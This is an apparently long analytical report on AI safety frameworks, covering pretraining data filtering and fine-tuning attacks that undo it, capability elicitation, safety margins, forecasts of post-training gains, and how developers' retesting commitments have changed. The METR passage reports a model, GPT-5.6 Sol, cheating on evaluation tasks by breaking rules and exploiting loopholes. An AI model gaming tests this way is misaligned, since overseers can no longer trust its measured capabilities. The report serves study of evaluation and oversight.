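Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some after removing documents about biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept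 the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) of fine-tuning on biology papers related to the removed material, about 300 million tokens in total. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, so an ordinary customer is unlikely to restore it by accident.

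Ten thousand steps is still a small attack. It used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the model, and a run took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the main obstacle would be getting good data, since their attack used part of a research collection that had cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle would disappear once someone published a suitable dataset.

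The filtered models could also use dangerous information they were given, doing well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An extra safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That point seems weaker when the model is an agent that finds and combines the information itself, as ChatGPT agent did in SecureBio's tests.

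The models in the experiment were small and weak by current standards, and the tests used questions about fairly harmless facts as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Filtering may also have to be thorough to work. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that cut.

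Later work has strengthened the method in some respects. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also trained against medical knowledge during pretraining. To make the resulting 1-billion-weight model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Medical knowledge is again a stand-in, and the model was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

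Results are less encouraging for specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to use fine-tuning to recover capabilities that data filtering was meant to exclude. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more compute than undoing a safeguard added later. These findings don't necessarily conflict. If undoing the later safeguard costs a few dollars, undoing the filter could cost a hundred times more and still be affordable.

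*A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts a defence as successful if the fine-tuned model either won't comply or has lost its general usefulness, but argues that such defences erode when the attacker keeps training. If a developer reports that a model withstood a certain number of training steps, an attacker may still succeed with more. Whether the defence is adequate therefore depends on how much training potential attackers are able and willing to do.

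Filtering also requires the developer to know which documents to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls accurate labelling at this scale a critical difficulty. It describes an alternative in which the developer confines unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training and then deletes those weights. In one study it cites, this worked even when the developer had identified only half of the harmful samples, a case where filtering fails. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading developers already do some basic filtering, but that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be missing from their data.

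It's less clear that filtering could work for hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question because attack and defence skills overlap heavily. A developer who removed everything useful to an attacker might end up with a model that couldn't secure its own code. The gpt-oss study suggests another difficulty, since that model was limited mostly by poor time management and clumsy tool use. Developers try to fix those weaknesses in every new model, and filtering out hacking text wouldn't prevent those improvements.

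## Can an assessment before release allow for later gains?

A developer has to assign a hazard tier before it can know which scaffolds, tools and fine-tuned versions people will build later. It can allow for them in three ways. It can test the model as hard as a capable adversary would, so that the measured score starts close to the model's effective capability. It can keep a safety margin and treat the model as dangerous while its score is still some way below the threshold. It can also forecast the gains and base the tier on the score it expects the model to reach.

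### Testing like an adversary

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined a tier partly by what an adversary could get a model to do with further work. A model belonged in AI Safety Level 3 if it could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, either as it was or after further work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and better prompts, using the best methods Anthropic knew at the time. For a model that cost $100 million to train, assessors had to consider what an attacker could do with up to $1 million.

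The 1% limit seemed high enough in 2023, when Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less compute than that, but it may be too low now. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model, so an attacker who did the same to a stolen base model would use far more compute than the definition covers.

Anthropic's own tests fell short of the adversary it had described. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortcomings, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its log of policy changes. Two were minor. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy. The other two matter more here:

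- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling, where the assessor collects several answers and keeps the best, and prompts that ask the model to reason step by step.
- In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy promised.

Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. That may have been right for the models of 2024, but the two missing techniques were old. On some of the tests that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, leaving out either technique would have hidden a gain larger than the sixfold margin.

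Anthropic explained that the three-day delay in testing had allowed its teams to refine their elicitation, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Thorough tests are more accurate, but if they come half as often, each tier has to stay correct for twice as long.

Other developers have mostly promised less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. On one criterion, a company earns points for describing how post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, affect its assessment of a model's capabilities. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps.

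| What the company should commit to | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Matching its elicitation to realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Accounting for post-training enhancements | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Tracking outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten companies at 10% or below |

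Even the best frameworks were stronger on drawing out what a model can do today than on allowing for what people might add later.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues did not count research papers or system cards, so OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss could not directly raise its score. They also checked only whether a commitment existed, without judging whether it was well designed. Their figures for Anthropic refer to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

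### What thorough testing costs

The cost of inference would soon limit a developer that wanted to match a determined attacker. Suppose an assessor tries each of 100 hacking tasks ten times with each of five scaffolds, for a total of 5,000 runs. AISI paid roughly $10 a run on average with a cap of 50 million tokens, and at that rate the runs would cost $50,000. If the assessor raises the cap to a billion tokens and spending rises in proportion, each run costs $200 and the total is $1 million to test one model in one field. AISI found that agents use billions of tokens on a task that would take a person a week, so a cap of a billion isn't extravagant.

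Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied left the cost of a run unchanged. But if an assessor includes one that raises it, such as picking the best of many answers, the extra cost applies to every task and every repetition.

The attacker has an easier job than the assessor. Someone with $10,000 can spend all of it on a single target, but an assessor who wanted to spend as much on each of 100 tasks would need $1 million. The assessor also can't know which task resembles the one the attacker will choose.

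Assessors can reduce the amount of testing they do. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed them to run easy tests first and move on to harder ones only if they saw warning signs. They can also save the largest budgets for tasks the model failed with a small budget. Another option is to measure the score at several budgets and extend the trend, but the trend has to come from the same kind of task. Extra tokens hardly helped on HealthBench, so an assessor who applied the trend from AISI's hacking tests to it would have wrongly predicted a large gain.

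Even with an unlimited budget, testers can only use methods that exist on the day of the test. To allow for scaffolds built later, the developer needs to add a safety margin or forecast the gains.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers keep a "safety buffer" by restricting capabilities that they expect later improvements to make dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy already had a buffer, though the company had chosen the buffer's size for a different reason.

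Anthropic measured the margin in effective compute, which is roughly the training compute a model would have needed if nobody had improved the training methods. It aimed for its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It also planned to test again each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, including in the middle of training. Because the sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, training could continue while the assessors worked. A separate check every three months covered gains from fine-tuning and tools.

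The factor of six was therefore meant to stop a model from overshooting during training. Because of this margin, Anthropic also expected that it would seldom have to withdraw a released model that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown.

How long a margin protects a released model depends on how fast enhancements improve. If they multiply the model's effective compute by g each year, a margin of a factor B lasts

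ln B / ln g years.

With B = 6 and g = 3, the margin lasts 1.79 / 1.10 = 1.63 years, or about 20 months. With g = 10, it lasts about 9 months.

| Yearly gain from enhancements | A sixfold margin lasts | Margin needed for two years | Margin needed for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 20 months | 9 | 27 |
| Factor of 10 | 9 months | 100 | 1,000 |

Both rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured how fast enhancements improve a single fixed model, and the rate probably differs between hacking and biology.

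Part of the margin may already be gone when the model is released. Under Anthropic's original schedule, a model could fall just short of the warning level at one check and then grow almost fourfold before the next. Only a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5 would remain, which would last about four months at the slower rate and two at the faster one.

A margin that lasts months may be enough for a hosted model, because it only has to last until the developer retests the model and acts on the result. Suppose the developer retests every six months and needs two more months to tighten its safeguards. Over those eight months, enhancements would multiply effective compute by 2.1 at the slower rate and 4.6 at the faster one, so a full sixfold margin would cover either.

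A developer that releases a model's weights openly can't act on new results afterward, so the margin has to cover all the gains that people will ever make. To cover just three years of gains at a factor of 10 per year, the developer would have to treat a model as dangerous if it was within a factor of 1,000 of the threshold. That rule would hold back many harmless models.

The formula also assumes steady progress, but enhancements arrive one at a time and some are very large. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos compiled scores on the programming test HumanEval. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 48% in March 2023. By October, it reached 87% with a scaffold that searches through possible solutions, while GPT-4 averaged 79% without one. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so a sixfold margin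 would have disappeared in seven months, most of it probably on the day the scaffold came out. The two GPT-3.5 tests may have used different versions of the model. The scaffold also needed roughly 80 to 170 times as much inference compute, though an attacker might well accept that.

To use a margin in compute, assessors have to convert it into points on a test. On the earlier invented scale, where ten times the training compute adds 10 points, a sixfold margin is 10 × log₁₀ 6 = 7.8 points. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, the same margin is 15.6 points. An assessor who doesn't know how the score depends on compute can't tell where to set the warning level.

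Anthropic had trouble with this step in 2024. It said its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. That reasoning applies better to larger models than to enhancements, because a new scaffold can produce a jump in capability without any change in scale.

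### An early forecast of enhancements

The choice between a factor of 3 and a factor of 10 matters a lot, so a forecast would help. Lifland and colleagues tried to make one for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They wanted to predict what a model released in one year could do with enhancements from later years, which developers of open weights need to know.

They took the compute-equivalent gains of about 20 enhancements from published papers, adjusted each by judgement to fit an "average task", and sorted them into five groups. They then estimated how much each group had added by October 2023:

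| Group | Combined gain |
|---|---|
| Further training on better data | 169 |
| Choosing among several answers | 161 |
| Prompting | 45 |
| Scaffolds | 44 |
| Tools | 16 |

Multiplying these figures gives a total gain of about 860 million, which is not credible because the groups overlap. For example, a model that has learned to reason well from better data gains less from a prompt that tells it to reason. Lifland and colleagues therefore counted the largest gain in full, raised the second largest to the power 0.6, the third largest to the power 0.6², and so on. With the figures in the table, this gives a total of about 45,000.

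When they repeated the calculation for earlier dates, the total had grown about tenfold a year. But that figure depends on an exponent of 0.6, which was a guess. With 0.3, the growth falls to about fourfold a year, and with 0.8 it rises to about fortyfold. A sixfold margin would last 16 months at the lower rate and 6 months at the higher one. They had little evidence for choosing among these exponents. They had expected the gains from two of the scaffolds to overlap heavily, but on one question-answering test the combined gain was almost exactly the product of the two.

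Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. It is too high as a measure of better methods alone, since newer enhancements also tend to use more compute. It may be too low because it leaves out enhancements they missed or could not quantify. They expected these two errors to roughly cancel. They also doubted that the gains for one model could continue indefinitely. No scaffold is likely to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, program as well as GPT-4. They recommended running experiments that keep the model fixed and forecasting its actual scores, without converting everything into compute.

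Some published rates of algorithmic progress may well exaggerate the gains to a fixed model, because they compare new models with old ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes post-training, is a 16- to 60-fold fall a year. Both estimates can include gains from better pretraining data and better model design, neither of which helps a model that people have already downloaded.

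### Prescriptive scaling

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used far more data and fewer guesses. They asked what score a developer can expect to reach on a test, given how much compute went into pretraining and how good post-training methods currently are. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the test scores of several thousand post-trained models, along with the pretraining compute of the base model behind each one.
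2. For each test, fit a curve that 98% of the models at any given level of compute fall on or below. Zhang and colleagues call this the capability boundary.
3. Fit the curve to models from one period, then count how many models from the next period score above it.

If z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, the curve is

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz)),

which rises in an S shape from a floor of y₀ to a ceiling of y₀ + L. If post-training methods haven't improved, about 2% of the newer models should score above it. A larger share means that the boundary has moved up.

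At 10^24 operations, the boundary is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems, 83% on a test of following instructions and 56% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. Suppose a developer's model, trained with that much compute, scores 35% in mathematics. Others have brought models with similar compute to 54%, so the developer should expect that someone could add 19 points and should set a tier that allows for that gain.

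The boundary was stable from one period to the next on four of the six tests, with the share of newer models at or below it staying within two percentage points of the intended 98%. It was less stable for instruction following, and it kept rising in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues then tested 2,400 more open models, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries were still above the best new scores on most tests, with mathematics again the main exception.

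The boundary for mathematics may have moved because post-training adds more to reasoning than to knowledge. Base models were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics. Such a forecast might therefore be more reliable for a biology test that relies on recalled facts than for a hacking test that requires long chains of steps. But Zhang and colleagues tested neither biology nor hacking, so this is only a guess.

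A 98% boundary is also somewhat too low for setting a hazard tier. The effective capability M(t) is a maximum, whereas the curve leaves out the top 2% of models by design, partly because outliers are common in the data. A two-point error can also double the share of newer models that exceed the curve, from the intended 2% to 4%.

The curves also describe models in general, whereas a tier applies to one model. A newer model with the same pretraining compute has different weights and may have learned from better data. All the open models were tested with one standard procedure, so the results show little about what new scaffolds, tools or larger inference budgets can add. Zhang and colleagues had good data, but on a quantity related to the one that matters here, which Lifland and colleagues tried to forecast with poor data. To settle the matter, researchers would still need to run the experiment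 that Lifland and colleagues proposed, retesting a fixed model with each new enhancement.

Zhang and colleagues did find a way to reduce testing. They chose the models that would add the most information, and recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and with as little as 5% on some tests. Someone could use the same approach to build boundaries for dangerous capabilities without testing every model.

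### When the first measurement is uncertain

Margins and forecasts both start from a measured score, which can itself be very uncertain. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model whose ARC-AGI-3 score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, a version it called "railfree", and a guide to setting up its own harness. Outside assessors can rarely expect better conditions, although OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

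METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon at a success rate of 50%, a lower bar than the 80% in AISI's figures. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Sol often broke the rules or exploited loopholes in the tasks. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts, as R&D World reported:

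| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. The two higher estimates are far beyond the longest tasks in the set. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed much of the data on long tasks, so the middle estimate has a wide interval.

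When assessors set a hazard tier, the usual rule of counting a cheated attempt as a failure may make a model look less capable than it is, because they don't find out whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success may overstate the model's capability, because a loophole in a test doesn't necessarily exist in the real world. In a hacking test, though, finding an unintended way in might be the skill the assessor wants to measure.

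Better elicitation wouldn't necessarily fix this, since a model that works harder at a task may also look harder for loopholes. A wider margin wouldn't help much either, because the developer has to measure it from a starting score, and METR's three candidate scores could put the same model in different tiers. The assessors would do better to close the loopholes and rerun the long tasks before anyone decides how much margin to add.

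## What do developers promise to re-examine after release?

No safety margin keeps a tier correct forever, so a developer also needs a rule for when to re-examine a released model. The largest developers address this in their safety frameworks, the mostly voluntary documents that define their tiers. A developer can re-examine a model on a schedule, when it takes a step such as launching a new product, or when there is evidence that the model can do more than its assessors thought. Only a rule based on evidence would respond directly to an outsider's new scaffold. Anthropic relies mainly on a schedule, and OpenAI on its own decisions to change what it offers.

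### Anthropic's triggers from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, as described earlier, required new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 of October 2024 kept the fourfold figure but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated post-training enhancements.

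For a released model, the six-month trigger mattered more. Effective compute rises mostly when a company trains a larger or better model, but people improve an old model's scaffolds and prompts without changing its weights. Because the trigger was based on time rather than capability, Anthropic could have waited almost half a year to assess a scaffold published in the first week, even if it improved the model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

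Version 2.0 also replaced the sixfold margin and the 1% limit on an attacker's further work with general requirements. Assessors had to match the effort they expected from real adversaries and give "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. Anthropic said that new research can make a specific method outdated, but the change left outsiders with no figure to hold the company to.

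Anthropic had still decided in advance how it would respond to a bad result. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the policy research group GovAI, explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

### Risk Reports

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, contains neither trigger. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models and safeguards together. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, it must publish one every three to six months. Each report covers every model that is public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers some internal models that pose greater risks.

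For each model, Anthropic must write a report that presents test results and other evidence, describes the safeguards and how well they work, and analyses the remaining risk. The report must also discuss whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report.

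| Version of the policy | When Anthropic must look again |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months for fine-tuning and tools |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated enhancements |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | In a Risk Report every three to six months, and after certain releases or findings about internal models |

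As written, the new schedule is at least as frequent as the six-month rule, and the public sees more of the reasoning. But the wording doesn't require assessors to retest an old model with the latest scaffolds. They could reuse the results from the model's release in a Risk Report and still include the "capability and alignment evaluations" that the policy requires.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) seems to give older models little attention, judging by its contents list. The chapter on misaligned behaviour starts on page 17. Its section on all models other than Mythos 5 and one called Model 2 starts on page 75, and the next section starts on page 76.

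Between Risk Reports, two events oblige Anthropic to publish an analysis of an individual model:

- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research.
- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days.

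The list has no entry for a model that is already public and turns out to be more capable than Anthropic thought. Suppose Anthropic releases a model in June, and in October an outsider publishes a scaffold that makes the model much better at designing chemical weapons. The rule about releases doesn't apply because Anthropic hasn't released anything new, and the rule about internal models doesn't cover weapons, so Anthropic can leave the discovery until the next Risk Report.

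A report may not cover a new scaffold until about seven months after the scaffold's release. If the scaffold comes out the day after a report's coverage date, that report may appear 30 days later without mentioning it, and the next one may be another six months away. A full sixfold margin would last that long even at the faster of the two illustrative rates used earlier, but Anthropic no longer promises that margin.

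There is a reasonable case for leaving the entry out, because an old model with a new scaffold is often still weaker than the developer's newest model, whose risks the developer has just analysed. If the newest model is safe enough to offer, the improved old one probably is too. This argument holds only if the old model's safeguards are at least as good. It doesn't apply when the scaffold improves the newest model, because the public analysis then describes a weaker version of the most dangerous model on offer.

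Anthropic can always act sooner than it has to. The company says in its account of version 3.1 that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit, and it is free to publish an extra analysis. An obligation would matter most when the company would rather not re-examine a model, for example just after a large customer had adopted it.

The policy treats weakened safeguards a little more strictly than new capabilities. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to that description or to record and report noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic also says it should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. A reduction like the one Anthropic made to Fable 5's biology blocks would fall under this rule, but the public might not see its analysis until months after the change.

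Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, linked to it as the current policy on 12 November. A revision may be coming, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes new voluntary steps by Anthropic that he hopes "to formalize over time". His proposals for legislation include risk assessments, testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in companies.

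### A threshold met by expectation

In November, Anthropic decided that it had met a threshold for AI that automates AI research, though no single model was the reason. A company can meet this threshold with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by doubling the pace of AI progress if automation plausibly contributed a lot to the doubling.

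Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company moving at double speed would gain a factor of about 81 in one. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because doubling the input to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

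Anthropic has rewritten this definition repeatedly. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without them. Each rewrite moves the threshold T without changing the models, so it can change a model's tier or keep it from changing.

In a 10 November filing for its planned share sale, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had reported that this model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

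There is a good reason to allow re-examination after release, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after a company has finished the research behind it. In October, Anthropic warned in a filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

The evidence for the summer was very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

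A rule based on expectations can take effect earlier than one based on results, but outsiders can't easily check it. METR could examine the data on past acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from publicly discussing some material, including some forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't identify the models Anthropic has in mind or specify how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

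The off-cycle rules don't clearly apply either, because they require Anthropic to analyse a particular model and this determination isn't about one. Anthropic must also obtain a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold, but the policy doesn't make clear whether that duty begins when the company as a whole has met the threshold and no existing model has. Anthropic has said that further reports will follow.

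### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic justifies the 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

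Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" here means past the research threshold, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not trigger that promise. Anthropic also dropped its detailed lists of safeguards for future tiers because it found them too rigid.

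The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with admitting the change openly and in advance. He still argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on, and had made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other's commitments. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

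In a second post, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and judges for itself whether a safety argument is strong enough. He counted the regular Risk Reports among the few commitments that seemed to matter.

The argument resumed in October when Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, listed the abandoned unilateral commitments among his reasons to doubt the company. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with his own list, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests very aggressively and supporting California's transparency law. These decisions had drawbacks for Anthropic and are evidence that it will sometimes put safety ahead of sales, but outsiders can't tell from them when it will retest a released model.

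Most of this dispute is about pausing, where Anthropic's argument is strongest, because a company that stops training alone may well fall behind less careful rivals. The argument is a much weaker reason to drop a trigger for retesting. Rerunning the chemistry tests on a released model takes staff and computing time, but the company doesn't have to stop anything, and the result is useful whatever competitors do. A company might fear that a bad result would force it to withdraw the model, but it could keep the duty to test without deciding in advance how to respond.

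Anthropic's better defence is its 2024 argument that frequent tests may be shallow. If that's right, the Risk Reports could be an improvement, provided they include new tests of old models. Also retesting a model when strong outside evidence appears, such as a published scaffold that doubles its score on a dangerous task, wouldn't require frequent testing, because such evidence would presumably be rare.

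### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold, unless the company's existing safeguards reports already address the risk. This includes new frontier models, significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model (such as opening it to fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding major features), and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

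OpenAI's framework is close to change impact analysis in IEC 61508, which begins when the company itself proposes a change. It covers added tools better than Anthropic's off-cycle list does. If OpenAI had connected o3's existing weights to ChatGPT agent's browser and terminal, the framework could have required a new assessment even though the model was the same.

The framework is vaguer about changes made by people outside OpenAI. The company promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed, but it doesn't set a schedule or say how large a capability gain would require it to act. If it finds reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework therefore commits OpenAI more clearly to a review when someone publishes a jailbreak than when someone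 publishes a scaffold that makes the model more capable.

OpenAI was more specific in its beta framework of December 2023, promising evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The 2025 version has no such figure. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic began to allow for competitors' behaviour ten months after that version.

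OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but the new version had apparently not appeared by September, when a study of such documents listed only the beta and the 2025 version. In November, OpenAI was still using the Critical level for GPT-6 Cyber, which fits the 2025 text but would also fit a new version that kept the same levels. It is therefore still unclear how OpenAI will treat a released model that outsiders have improved.

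### Promises that change

That study, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of safety frameworks and asked whether readers could learn about the changes from the developers' own announcements. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The method had four steps:

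1. Identify each commitment, which could be anything from "must" to "may", and find its counterpart in the next version.
2. Record whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it to another document, and note any new commitments.
3. Count a change as material if it affected the commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence, who had to act, or what the developer would disclose.
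4. Check whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Eight of the pairs came with an account of the changes. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, and the accounts omitted 118 of them. For another 134, the accounts named the commitment or its general type but not what had changed or in which direction. A reader therefore couldn't fully identify 64% of the changes from the accounts ((118 + 134) / 392). If a vague mention counts as disclosure, 30% of the changes were undisclosed.

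| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

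Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had a rule much like Anthropic's, aiming to evaluate models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Zhu found that DeepMind later removed a number from one of its thresholds. DeepMind had defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research partly by the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate, but changed this to acceleration "from historical rates". DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but a vaguer threshold makes retesting less useful, because assessors who get the same new result can disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

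Meta's 2026 revision, by contrast, mostly added commitments, 57 in all. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published no account of any of its four revisions, so readers have to compare the versions themselves. One of those revisions, made between December 2025 and June 2026, weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments.

None of these counts shows how quickly a company would respond to a better scaffold. Stelling and colleagues' scores for tracking outside changes, described earlier, are more direct evidence. Only DeepMind and Meta scored above 10%.

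Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found that 75% of the traced changes (230 of 306) weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Leaving out the commitments that only moved gives the same percentage. The count excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all material changes were weakenings, so the frameworks were growing while many of their older promises became looser. Zhu also counts every commitment equally, although a promise to pause development matters far more than a promise about the format of a report.

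Perhaps more tellingly, where developers gave an account, readers couldn't fully identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs. The people who write these announcements may be keener to describe the new measures they have worked on, and Zhu doesn't infer that anyone hid the changes on purpose.

The coding depended heavily on AI models. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu settled unclear and disputed cases. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items. They agreed closely with the final codes on which changes were material. Agreement on whether a developer had announced a change was only about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, the distinction that accounts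 for the gap between the 64% and 30% figures.

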